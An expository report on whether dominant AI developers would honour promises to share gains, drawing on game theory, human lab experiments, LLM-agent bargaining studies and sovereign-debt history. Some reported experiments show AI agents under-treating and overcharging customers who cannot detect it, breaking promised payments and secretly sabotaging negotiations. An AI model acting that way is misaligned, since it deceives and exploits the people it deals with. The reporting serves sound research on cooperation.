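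Retaliation by competitors is no more effective in a short race. *To regulate or not* includes companies that start out careful and then copy their rival's last move. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, confirm that adding such companies does not make the short race safer, although the same strategy often sustains cooperation in other repeated games. Sanctions that slow a careless rival can work. If a careful company can stop its rival completely, even by stopping itself too, carefulness spreads throughout the dilemma zone. But sanctions can suppress useful risk-taking where the danger is low. Rewards that speed up careful companies, such as shared knowledge or staff, avoid that problem.

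## Laboratory experiments with people

A developer may keep a promise to a country because the two will deal with each other again, because other countries are watching, or because the country could take its business elsewhere. These reasons usually occur together in real markets, so it is hard to tell which matters. Economists can separate them in a laboratory by paying people to play a simplified bargaining game and changing one condition at a time.

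### Meeting the same partner again

Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, set up a small labour market with students in Zurich. In each session, seven students played firms and ten played workers. A firm could hire only one worker per round, so at least three workers were always unemployed. Firms offered a wage and asked for a level of effort from 1 to 10. Once a worker accepted, the firm had to pay the wage, and the worker then chose how hard to work. Each unit of effort earned the firm 10 points, while the highest effort cost the worker only 18 points in total. An unemployed worker received 5 points.

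Different groups played different versions, each for 15 rounds. In the first, the computer gave everybody a new identity number every round, so nobody could recognise a former partner. In the second, people kept their numbers, and a firm could make a private offer to a worker who had served it well. In the third, people also kept their numbers, but workers had to deliver the effort they had agreed to, as if a court enforced every contract perfectly. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2011), in *Competition and Relational Contracts*, ran the same three versions with ten firms and seven workers. The two experiments involved 493 students in total, who earned roughly $20 an hour.

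| Average points per deal | Firm | Worker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers plentiful, partners unrecognisable | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Workers plentiful, partners can meet again | 29 | 29 | 58 |
| Workers plentiful, contracts enforced | 60 | 17 | 77 |
| Workers scarce, partners unrecognisable | 8 | 35 | 43 |
| Workers scarce, partners can meet again | 13 | 44 | 57 |
| Workers scarce, contracts enforced | 23 | 56 | 79 |

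When workers were plentiful, the chance to deal with each other again raised average effort from 3.3 to 6.9 and nearly doubled the two sides' combined earnings. Repeated dealing alone achieved about 60 per cent of the improvement from perfect enforcement when workers were plentiful, and about 40 per cent when they were scarce. These gains came from private memory, not public reputation, because no firm could see how a worker had treated other firms.

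Everybody knew which round was the last, so if all the students had cared only about money, workers should have chosen an effort of 1 throughout. But about half of the workers gave the firm at least 30 per cent of the gains even when they could not recognise the firm in later rounds. Such people give selfish workers a reason to imitate them for a while, much as Kreps and Wilson's ordinary store imitates one that enjoys fighting. With fixed identities, average effort rose slightly until about the eleventh round and then fell sharply, which suggests that many workers had kept their effort up to protect their next offer. It is unclear how much of this carries over to companies, because a fair-minded manager, unlike a student in an experiment, has to answer to investors.

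Workers, the weaker side, did better without a court to enforce contracts. When there were too many workers, they competed by accepting low wages. Enforcement then held them to those bargains, and they received only 17 of 77 points. When effort was voluntary, firms had to pay well to get it, and each side received 29 points. A court can protect a weak partner only as well as the contract it enforces, so a partner that can still withhold something valuable after payment may do better in an informal relationship.

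However, only the workers in this market could cheat, so Brown and colleagues tested whether a weak party keeps its word to a strong one. With promises to share the gains from AI, the strong party is the one that could cheat. Brown and colleagues cite an experiment by Wu and Roe (2007) that is closer to this case. It also had more workers than jobs, but firms could go back on the wages they had promised, and continuing relationships gave them a reason to pay. In a later experiment, Roe and Wu first measured how selfish each participant was, and found that concern for reputation disciplined selfish firms as well as selfish workers. This is fairly direct evidence that a stronger party will keep promises out of self-interest. But a firm in a small laboratory market depends far more on each worker than a leading developer does on any one country.

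When workers were scarce, they left their firms more often, accepting 72 per cent of renewed offers compared with 98 per cent when jobs were scarce. Relationships of six or more rounds made up 23 per cent of deals instead of 45 per cent, although with five sessions of each kind some of that difference could be chance. Average effort hardly changed, at 6.7 compared with 6.9, because firms paid more and workers responded to better pay. In this market, better alternatives raised the income of the weaker side, the workers, by half, from 29 to 44, without damaging cooperation. The gain came largely out of the firms' earnings, which fell from 29 to 13.

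These habits are not universal. When university students in Ghana played a similar employment game, employers did not reliably respond to poor work with lower offers, and workers had little reason to fear being caught slacking. Students in Britain, however, punished low effort and rewarded high effort much as those in Zurich had. How strongly people expect a partner to carry out a threat to leave may therefore differ a lot between countries, or between a company's home market and the foreign governments it deals with.

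### Being watched and being replaceable

Public reputation is easier to study in a *trust game*. One player, the trustor, decides whether to give the other player, the trustee, something that will grow in value. The trustee can then return part of the gains or keep everything.

*Competition fosters trust* (Huck, Lünser and Tyran, 2012) found little trust, and little reason for it, when trustees were anonymous. Efficiency quadrupled once trustors could identify trustees, but it still reached only a third of the best possible level. Surprisingly, giving trustors the complete history of every trustee made no difference. Competition among trustees, together with a small amount of information, eliminated almost all of the trust problem.

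A likely explanation is that a trustor who learns that a trustee cheats can do little with the information unless there is someone else to trade with. Zhang and colleagues' evolutionary model also produced more fairness when recipients could walk away. If the result carries over to AI, published audits and scorecards of developers' conduct would add little where customers have no good alternative, and a credible rival might do more than a much better record of past behaviour. A credible rival may be harder to find in AI than in the laboratory, where trustees offer much the same thing, because the second-best AI model may be noticeably worse than the best.

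People sometimes choose a fair partner over a more capable one. *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* (Raihani and Barclay, 2016) used a version of the dictator game in which choosers compared possible partners by wealth and by how fairly they shared. When two partners were equally fair or unfair, choosers typically preferred the richer one. Between a rich, stingy partner and a poor, fair one, they preferred the fair one.

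That preference was strongest when wealth was unstable, which makes sense because a rich partner may not stay rich. Customers who expect a developer's lead to last have less reason to choose a fairer rival. Governments also choose for other people, so if an official picks a weaker medical system because its supplier is fairer, patients may get worse care. A study of individuals who divide small sums among themselves can't show how officials would weigh that tradeoff.

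### What the richer partner gains from cooperating

In Brown and colleagues' market, bargaining power came from scarcity. In many AI bargains, one side also contributes far more than the other. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) studied this difference in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, with 436 people recruited online and matched in pairs. In each round, both players received an endowment and decided how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied each contribution by that player's productivity and divided the pot equally. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, after which each further round had a 50 per cent chance of taking place.

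The two players always received 100 tokens a round between them, but Hauser and colleagues varied the split and whose contributions grew more. The table shows what each player would gain, compared with no cooperation, if both always contributed everything. Where endowments differ, player 1 is richer.

| Treatment | Endowments | Productivity | Player 1's gain | Player 2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
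| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 30 | 30 |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 5 | 55 |
| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 30 | 30 |
| Richer player more productive | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| Richer player less productive | 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 | −2.5 | 47.5 |

Pairs generated the largest surplus of the five treatments when the richer player was also the more productive one. Most rich players in these pairs matched the percentage their partner gave, even though this meant contributing three times as many tokens. When the richer player was the less productive one, cooperation quickly broke down, and rich players often matched only the number of tokens their partner gave.

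This is largely because full cooperation would have left a rich but less productive player slightly worse off than no cooperation, so no threat to stop cooperating could have made cooperating worthwhile. The same happens if the endowments are unequal enough. With productivity at 1.6 for both players and endowments of 90 and 10, the richer player loses 18 tokens a round by contributing everything and gains only 8 from the partner's contribution. Hauser and colleagues prove that full cooperation is never stable when one player holds too much of the total.

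Many rich players cooperated when they stood to gain 12.5 tokens and their partner 62.5, which is encouraging, but it is less clear that a dominant developer would. The rules required an equal split of the pot, so the richer player could decide only how much to contribute. A real dominant party would probably demand a larger share before contributing anything. The payments were also small, at $1 for taking part plus an average bonus of $1.70, and some people who would give up a few cents for fairness would not give up a few billion dollars.

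*How does inequality affect cooperation and coordination?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, summarises experiments by Wang, Couto and Hilbe with colleagues at Beijing Normal University. Unequal players could start with mismatched expectations of each other and take longer to settle on a good joint outcome. A preference for fairness was still noticeable, even though the experimenters had imposed the inequality. The mismatched expectations are a reason for the parties to an AI agreement to state early and precisely what each thinks it is owed.

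### Punishing a stronger partner

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other can accept or reject the offer. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. According to *Know your neighbor*, proposers usually offer between 25 and 50 per cent, and responders typically reject offers below 20 per cent. A responder who rejects 2 out of 10 gives up little to punish the proposer, who loses 8. A country that punished a developer by dropping a service it depends on would give up far more.

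Responders also care about what the proposer could have done instead. *Fairness overrides reputation* describes experiments in which the proposer chose between offering 2 out of 10 and one other division. Responders rejected the offer of 2 far more often when the alternative was an equal split than when it was for the proposer to keep everything. A developer may therefore face less resistance if it can persuade its partners that it had no better terms to offer, whether or not that is true.

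The effect of weakness on responders is less consistent. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a 2026 review, lists studies in which people accepted unfair offers because they saw their own position as weak or had no opportunity to punish. People with a better option elsewhere tended to reject such offers. But in another study it lists, feeling powerless led people to reject unfair offers in retaliation.

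*The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) tested directly whether weak players punish strong ones. The study recruited 120 people in London for a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 50 rounds, though participants knew only that it would last between 20 and 100. After each round, either player could pay one unit to punish the other, which took four units from the target if the punisher was strong but only one if the punisher was weak. Everyone played one game against an equal and one against a stronger or weaker player, and anyone could sit out a round.

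| Share of occasions | Weak against weak | Weak against strong | Strong against strong | Strong against weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 70% | 77% | 84% | 78% |
| Cooperated, then punished a partner who cheated | 25% | 31% | 39% | 59% |
| Retaliated after punishment for cheating | 0% | 21% | 24% | 0% |
| Sat out the round | 12% | 19% | 8% | 4% |

Weak players punished strong partners in 31 per cent of the cases where the weak player had cooperated and the strong one had cheated, about half as often as strong players punished weak ones. Strong players never retaliated against a weak punisher, though the whole experiment included only 107 opportunities for retaliation.

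*Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016) reports a follow-up in which another 120 people could choose how much to cooperate, and a strong player's punishment reduced the target's payoff by six units. When a partner cooperated less than they did, weak players now punished strong partners in 14 per cent of cases and weak partners in 19 per cent. Strong players punished weak partners in 41 per cent of cases. Both types retaliated, and Bone and colleagues found no clear sign that a partner's strength affected how readily they did so, so weak players can't count on punishing strong partners without retaliation.

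Punishment also failed to improve anyone's behaviour in either experiment. In the 2015 game, strong players who had cheated a cooperative weak partner switched to cooperation 61 per cent of the time after punishment and 59 per cent of the time without it. Strong players punished by another strong player switched to cooperation 22 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent without punishment. Players chose whom to punish, so these comparisons may partly reflect who attracted punishment. A partner's cooperation seemed to matter more. Cheats switched to cooperation 48 per cent of the time if their partner had cooperated and 10 per cent if their partner had also cheated.

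The ability to punish may still have worked as a threat. In both experiments, both weak and strong players cooperated more when their partner was strong. In the 2015 game, strong players cooperated in 84 per cent of rounds with a partner who could do them serious harm and in 78 per cent with one who could not. The difference is modest, but it fits the theory that a strong party treats partners better when losing their goodwill would hurt. It also suggests that a weak partner might gain more from acquiring a serious sanction than from often using a weak one.

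The failure of punishment in these experiments is limited evidence that it would fail elsewhere. A strong player's punishment cost its target 24 pence in the earlier experiment and 12 pence in the later one. A player who gained 3 units by cheating a cooperative partner still finished the round ahead of that partner after paying a fine of 4, because the partner had lost 2 and then paid 1 to punish. Bone and colleagues also note that the instructions called the players "type 1" and "type 2", so participants may never have felt dominant or subordinate. The computer assigned these roles at random, and nobody could use an advantage in one round to build a larger one, whereas an AI developer can.

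Exit was also unrealistically easy. A weak player who disliked a partner's behaviour could skip a round and return in the next, and weak players facing strong ones skipped 19 per cent of the time. Experiments with such easy exit will tend to overstate how well weak partners can protect themselves when they cannot realistically leave, as with hospitals that depend on one developer's system.

Secrecy may weaken resistance further. Bone and colleagues describe an experiment by Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah (2014) in which a senior worker could tell a junior partner how much to contribute and punish disobedience. Juniors refused to obey when they knew the senior was exploiting them, but were more likely to comply when they had incomplete information about the senior's earnings. A country that cannot see what a developer earns from the country's data would be in much the same position.

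Punishment may work better in groups. In an experiment by Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), several players contributed to a shared fund and could punish one another with unequal force. Low contributors gave more after being punished, and they could not retaliate because they did not know who had punished them. Strong players still punished more and earned more than weak ones. Governments that respond together to a developer's breach could gain some of the same protection from retaliation, because the developer would find it harder to single one of them out. They would still have to resist separate offers, as Cologne did when Bruges tried to split the Hansa.

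## Experiments with AI agents

Large companies have begun to let AI agents, programs that pursue a goal with little supervision, bargain on their behalf. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that Boeing and BP use similar services. If agents come to bargain over data, computing time and prices, how they treat each other will affect how the gains from AI are divided.

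Agents are also convenient experimental subjects because a language model can play by any rules described in words, which lets researchers change the rules and keep the same players. An agent told to earn as much as it can represents a company's profit motive better than a student in a laboratory, who may simply like being fair. But it is a worse stand-in for a company in other ways, since it has no shareholders or staff and its training may have left it with odd habits.

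### Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts compared

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play the same four games under several sets of rules. They told each model to maximise its own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering.

All four games reward selfishness in a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns nothing. In the public goods game, each of three players can give up 1 point so that everyone, including the giver, gains half a point. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, plus $2 for whoever named it and minus $2 for the other, so each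 wants to slightly undercut the other. The trust game is the closest to a promise to share. One player can invest, and the other can then leave both with 10 or keep all 20. An investor who expects the other player to keep everything does not invest, and each gets 4.

Tewolde and colleagues added one of four mechanisms to these games:

- Under *repetition*, the same players met again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and could see the last three rounds.
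- Under *reputation*, players got new partners every round and saw a record of each partner's recent games. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, and their partners in turn.
- Under *mediation*, a player could hand its decision to a third party with a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone else had delegated too.
- Under *contracts*, players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

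For mediation and contracts, the agents wrote the proposals themselves and voted on which one to use.

In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, the players can reach that outcome in an equilibrium of the modified game. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation also need a high enough chance of another round. The proof relies on a threat to return permanently to the original equilibrium after any breach. In the trust game, a player who keeps everything gains 10 at once but then loses 6 in every later round. With an 80 per cent chance of each further round, the expected later losses total 24, so sharing is the better choice. As with the folk theorem, cooperation is only one of the possible outcomes, and universal defection remains an equilibrium.

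The practical results, from more than 50,000 decisions, were far less equal. In the table, 0 means players earned what they would if everyone defected, and 1 means they earned what they would if everyone cooperated.

| Rules | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | Not tested |
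| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.227 | Not tested |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The last column shows the results of a simulation in which users kept switching to the models that earned more. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, died out. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that had undermined cooperation died out instead. This is encouraging because it suggests that competitive pressure need not make agents more ruthless if the rules are good. But the simulation did not test reputation, which Tewolde and colleagues could not include because partners changed every round.

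Reputation seems to have failed partly because players gained so little from a good record. The models defected against partners who had defected in the previous round 80 to 100 per cent of the time, yet they were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, the models other than Gemini started by free-riding or undercutting at least half the time, so many players had a bad record almost immediately. In their written reasoning, the models expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58 per cent of decisions under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism. Contrary to the theory, reputation even worked slightly better when further rounds were less likely.

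Tewolde cautions in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the experiment compared particular designs and that other kinds of reputation might rank differently. The agents saw histories but had no way to agree on what counted as good behaviour. That is a reasonable explanation for the low scores, but governments judging a developer's conduct would often have the same difficulty.

Contracts produced the largest total but divided it unequally. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.557 and GPT-4o 0.450. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The game enforced every contract perfectly and at no cost, so 0.801 is probably close to the best contracts could do with these models.

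### Reputation with the freedom to leave

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), got much better results from reputation. They built RepuNet for 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, some with cooperative personalities and some with selfish ones. After each meeting, an agent wrote a short opinion of its partner and gave it a score from −1 to 1. It could then gossip about that partner, and could also cut the connection so that the two would not deal with each other again.

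The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, and played an investment game. In the investment game, one agent proposed how to split the proceeds, the other invested money, which doubled, and the first then chose whether to honour the split. The table shows the share of cooperative choices in the final five rounds.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
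|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Cooperative agents formed tight clusters and excluded agents that cheated. Gossip added little, and about 90 per cent of it in the energy-saving scenario was praise. Agents that so rarely pass on bad news would be poor at organising a collective boycott.

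The most important difference between RepuNet and Tewolde and colleagues' experiment is probably that agents in RepuNet could stop dealing with a cheat. Tewolde and colleagues' agents met partners at random, so they could punish a cheat only by defecting, which later partners could easily mistake for cheating. Similarly, Huck and colleagues found that people made little use of complete records until they had other partners to choose from. But being able to leave was not enough by itself. Agents without reputations could also form connections, but they did so sparsely or indiscriminately, and cooperation collapsed.

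Other differences could explain some of the gap. RepuNet turned each history into a plain opinion and a number, which may be easier for a model to use than a list of past moves. Its instructions also directed agents' attention to reputation, and some of the agents were cooperative from the start. The cooperative start may matter less than it seems, because *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies agents that care only about themselves and, according to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), finds that gossip can sustain cooperation if agents read each other's messages before they act.

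The group could also shut out a cheat at little cost because no agent in RepuNet was indispensable, unlike a dominant developer.

### When buyers put up with cheating

Garage customers often cannot tell whether they needed the repair they paid for. Someone buying an AI service may likewise be unable to tell whether the developer supplied its best model or a cheaper one. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market of this kind with GPT-5.1 in every role.

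Four experts competed for four customers over 16 rounds. Each customer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the experts could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer, and staying out of the market paid 1.6. Experts could therefore give everyone the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. In some markets, customers could recognise an expert they had used before but could not see how that expert had treated anyone else.

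Experts instructed to maximise their own income planned to under-treat nearly every customer with a big problem, whether or not customers could recognise the experts. Customers could see from their earnings when a problem had not been solved, but they still entered the market once prices had fallen. A customer who always gets the cheap treatment can expect to earn 5 minus the price, so at a price of 4 it would do better by staying out. Over the 16 rounds, the four customers earned a total of $55 when they could recognise the experts and $160 when they could not. They would have earned about $102 if they had never bought anything.

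The effect reversed when the experts had no stated goal. Customers then earned $184 when they could recognise the experts and $103 when they could not, although the recognisable experts still under-treated about 87 per cent of big problems. It is hard to find a general rule in these results, except that customers never punished cheating enough to stop it. All the players knew which round was the last, so under standard theory reputation should not restrain selfish experts. But under the same theory customers should also have stayed away at these prices, and people playing the experts in the same game cheated somewhat less when customers could recognise them.

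The experts' instructions made far more difference than reputation did. Experts instructed to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer under-treated fewer than 5 per cent of big problems. In single-round markets, making experts liable for solving the problem eliminated under-treatment, but selfish experts still overcharged.

A model's apparent generosity can also depend on whom it is acting for. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models to make offers in the ultimatum game, with stakes from $10 to $10,000. Average offers ranged from 7.5 per cent of the total for GPT-5 mini to 67.9 per cent for Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta. By one of the paper's estimates, Meta's larger Llama 3.3 offered another AI about 92 per cent of $10 when it played for itself, but only 20 per cent when it was advising a person. Four of the six models also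 became less generous as the stakes rose. A model that shares freely in a test may therefore offer much less when it acts for a client and a lot of money is involved.

Buyers might fail to punish a cheat because they have not identified it, or because they do not act on what they know. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues separated these explanations in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026). Five agents negotiated a series of projects, each needing four votes out of five, while one of them secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each project, the agents scored one another for trustworthiness. By the fifth project, they gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments in the main setting.

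Having these scores did not significantly increase the number of agreements. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, improved only when its instructions also explained how to use the scores. With one hard bargainer among the four honest agents, its agreement rate then rose from 45.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur more accurately in some conditions but gained less. Every project had a deal that the four honest agents could have passed without the saboteur, but some of them voted against acceptable deals because they assumed the deals could not pass once the saboteur opposed them. Potential members of a boycott can make the same mistake if each assumes the others will not join.

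### Stronger and weaker agents

Most of these experiments put the agents in roughly equal positions. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) made one side more dependent than the other. In its game, CT-Bench, two players, Red and Blue, cross a board of red and blue squares. Each starts with chips of their own colour and pays for each square with a chip of that square's colour. A player who reaches the far corner earns 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. On half of the 80 boards, Red could cross alone, but Blue needed at least one chip from Red.

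Players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises. Across six models, agents broke 32 per cent of them because they were unwilling to pay or out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract that transferred chips automatically. On the unequal boards, this raised Blue's average reward by 68 per cent and did not significantly change Red's.

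In Brown and colleagues' labour market, by contrast, enforcement held workers to the low wages they had accepted. The contracts in CT-Bench were more even, and on 49 per cent of the unequal boards each player covered the same number of squares for the other. Wyse and colleagues suggest that Red may not have seen how to use its advantage. If so, the weaker side's gain depended on Red bargaining badly, and a more capable Red might have demanded much more.

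There is some evidence for that in another version, where the contracts transferred points. Points are easier to bargain over than routes across a board. On 39 per cent of the unequal boards, only one player received any points. When Red made take-it-or-leave-it offers, it gained on average 7.4 points more than it gave. The wording of contracts also mattered. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 79 per cent of the time with a contract in computer code, 61 per cent with no contract and 46 per cent with a contract in ordinary language. Agents with ordinary-language contracts often declined further trades because they wrongly believed that the contract already gave them what they needed.

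The same model played both sides in CT-Bench, so the players differed in position but not in skill. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect of a difference in skill. The company recruited 69 of its employees, gave each a budget of $100, and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded without further human involvement. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals for real belongings, worth just over $4,000 in total.

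Anthropic also ran three other copies of this market. In two of the four, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no measurable effect on prices after Anthropic controlled for higher asking prices.

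The people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. The participants were colleagues trading small items, and Anthropic sells both models, so this is modest evidence about markets in general. But people would probably find a bad deal even harder to recognise when buying something less familiar than a bicycle.

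Liang and Xu give reason to doubt that the stronger model always gets the better deal. They ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. In the main set of negotiations, agents reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time, but the weakest group of models accepted contracts that would lose one side money in 19.2 per cent of cases. The middle group did so in 0.6 per cent of cases, and the strongest group never did.

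Stronger models avoided disasters and created more value, but they did not always keep more of it. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's strongest model was highly capable, but as a seller it kept only 27 per cent of the gains against the other companies' best models. The advantage Anthropic found was between two models from the same family. A customer comparing models from different families may need to know how each one bargains as a buyer or a seller, which general tests of ability will not measure.

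The patience that the instructions gave each agent had the largest influence on the division, explaining 90 per cent of the variation that the design produced. Muthoo argued that poverty makes a country eager to settle, but a poor country could tell its agent to bargain as if it were in no hurry. This is an opportunity for weak parties, though the experiment makes it look easier than it would be. Both agents knew both patience levels and took them as given, whereas a developer negotiating with a country short of money would have good reason to think the country was bluffing.

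### Losses that nobody notices

The earlier calculation of the enforceable share assumed that the partner always notices a missed payment and withdraws. Suppose instead that it notices and withdraws with probability q, and otherwise carries on as before. The dominant party will then pay as long as

s ≤ δq(100 − d) / (1 − δ + δq).

With δ = 0.9 and d = 20, the enforceable share is 72 if the partner always responds (q = 1). It falls to 65 if q is one half, 38 if q is one tenth, and 7 if q is one hundredth. A partner can therefore miss half of all breaches and still be in a fairly strong position, but it has hardly any protection if it misses almost all of them.

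The probability q depends on both noticing a breach and acting on it. The agents in Sarker and colleagues' experiment usually knew who was obstructing them but made poor use of that knowledge, and the customers in Erlei and Meub's market kept buying at a loss. A partner that notices nine breaches in ten but acts on only a tenth of those has a q of 0.09, which gives an enforceable share of 36, half the share under certain punishment. Better information would barely help such a partner, but a rule that made it respond automatically could help a lot.

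In Anthropic's market, people did not notice the loss. A dominant party can also choose breaches that are hard to see. If a developer skipped a $2.5 million payment, the news would report it, but the developer could gain the same amount by taking an extra $2.50 on each of a million deals, and no customer would think the price was unfair.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) examines marketplaces for AI agents in which the platform sees only noisy and biased complaints and never learns what the seller did. Customers cannot report losses they have not noticed, so other customers cannot punish the seller for them. A seller could therefore overcharge everyone slightly and still have an excellent rating.

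Anthropic discovered the price gap by comparing sales of the same goods by different models, which no participant could do during the trading. An auditor with access to many similar deals could make the same kind of comparison and publish the results, giving customers a reason to leave or renegotiate. Automatic checks on individual contracts would catch less. Liang and Xu recommend them for weaker models, to stop agents from accepting deals that lose money, but a contract that gives the weaker side 27 per cent of the gains instead of half would pass because it is still profitable for that side.

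## Historical evidence from sovereign debt and pandemic sharing

A foreign bank that lends to a government hands over its money first and relies on the government to repay it later. No court can make a government raise taxes to repay. Even a poor country is therefore the stronger party once it has the money, and it could gain a lot by defaulting (failing to pay on time). Yet most governments pay most of the time. Between 1820 and 2012, those with foreign debts spent about 18 per cent of the time in default.

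### Why governments repay

*Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) and a companion article from the same year give the standard explanation of why countries repay. Countries borrow to get through bad years, for example after a failed harvest or a fall in export prices. If lenders shut out any country that defaults, it has to face every later bad year without credit. It will repay as long as that prospect is worse than the cost of repaying, so sensible lenders stop lending before the debt grows past that point. This limit corresponds to the enforceable share, with a debt payment in place of a share of the gains.

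In 1989 the economists Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff proved that the threat of losing future loans cannot by itself support any lending if a defaulter can still save and buy insurance abroad. Suppose a country owes 100, the most it will ever owe, at 5 per cent interest. In a good year, it is due to pay 25, which covers 5 of interest and cuts the debt to 80. In the bad year that follows, it borrows 20, which brings the debt back to 100 and leaves it 16 to spend after paying 4 in interest.

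If it defaults in the good year instead, it can put 20 in a foreign bank and spend the other 5. By the bad year the 20 has grown to 21, and the country can withdraw all of it, 5 more than its lenders would have provided. It can repeat this cycle forever and be 5 better off every year. Its savings always equal the gap between 100 and what its debt would have been, so they never fall below zero. Real harvests do not alternate so regularly, so the country would also need insurance that it pays for in advance, but the reasoning is the same. Lenders who expect this will not lend.

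The proof does not rule out other reasons to repay. Bulow and Rogoff thought lenders relied on direct penalties, such as legal action abroad or interference with trade. The proof also assumes someone will hold a defaulter's savings on normal terms. If foreign banks refused its deposits, or its old creditors could seize them, the threat of exclusion would again give it a reason to repay.

### What defaulters lose

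In the nineteenth century, lenders generally refused to lend to governments in default. The political scientist Michael Tomz studied 16 governments that defaulted between 1820 and 1870, and found that only Greece borrowed abroad while still in default. Greece did so in 1833, after Britain, France and Russia guaranteed the loan.

Cruces and Trebesch found that governments that imposed larger losses on lenders later paid higher interest and waited longer for new credit, so they doubt that lenders simply forget. They studied 180 cases between 1970 and 2010 in which governments renegotiated debts to foreign banks and bondholders, and investors lost about 37 per cent on average. Modern lenders still look more forgiving than earlier ones. *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* notes that countries seemed to return to the market faster after several of the crises that began with Russia's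 default in 1998 than they had in earlier decades.

Lenders that avoid a country after a default may be responding partly to its hardship rather than to bad faith. Graf von Luckner, Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch found that creditors lost more when the borrower was poorer or new to the market, and most of all after shocks such as wars and revolutions. Lenders might avoid a country in that condition even if it had never missed a payment.

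*Beyond Market Exclusion* (Graf von Luckner and Horn, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence, tracking 54,881 loans and bonds of 120 developing and emerging economies by lender from 1970 to 2020. Earlier studies put the typical exclusion from borrowing after a default at three to seven years, but they mostly looked at total debt, which can fall even while a country is taking out new loans. The 2025 study found a median of nine months. About two thirds of defaulters got new credit from some private foreign lender within a year, well before they had settled with their old lenders.

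However, more than half of a country's private foreign lenders never lent to it again after a default. Most of the new loans came from specialists in lending to countries in distress, while the bond market stayed closed for much longer. New credit fell by 53 per cent on average and by about 90 per cent in the worst year, the fourth, and took more than a decade to recover fully. These estimates control for many differences between countries, but defaults tend to happen during crises that would reduce lending anyway.

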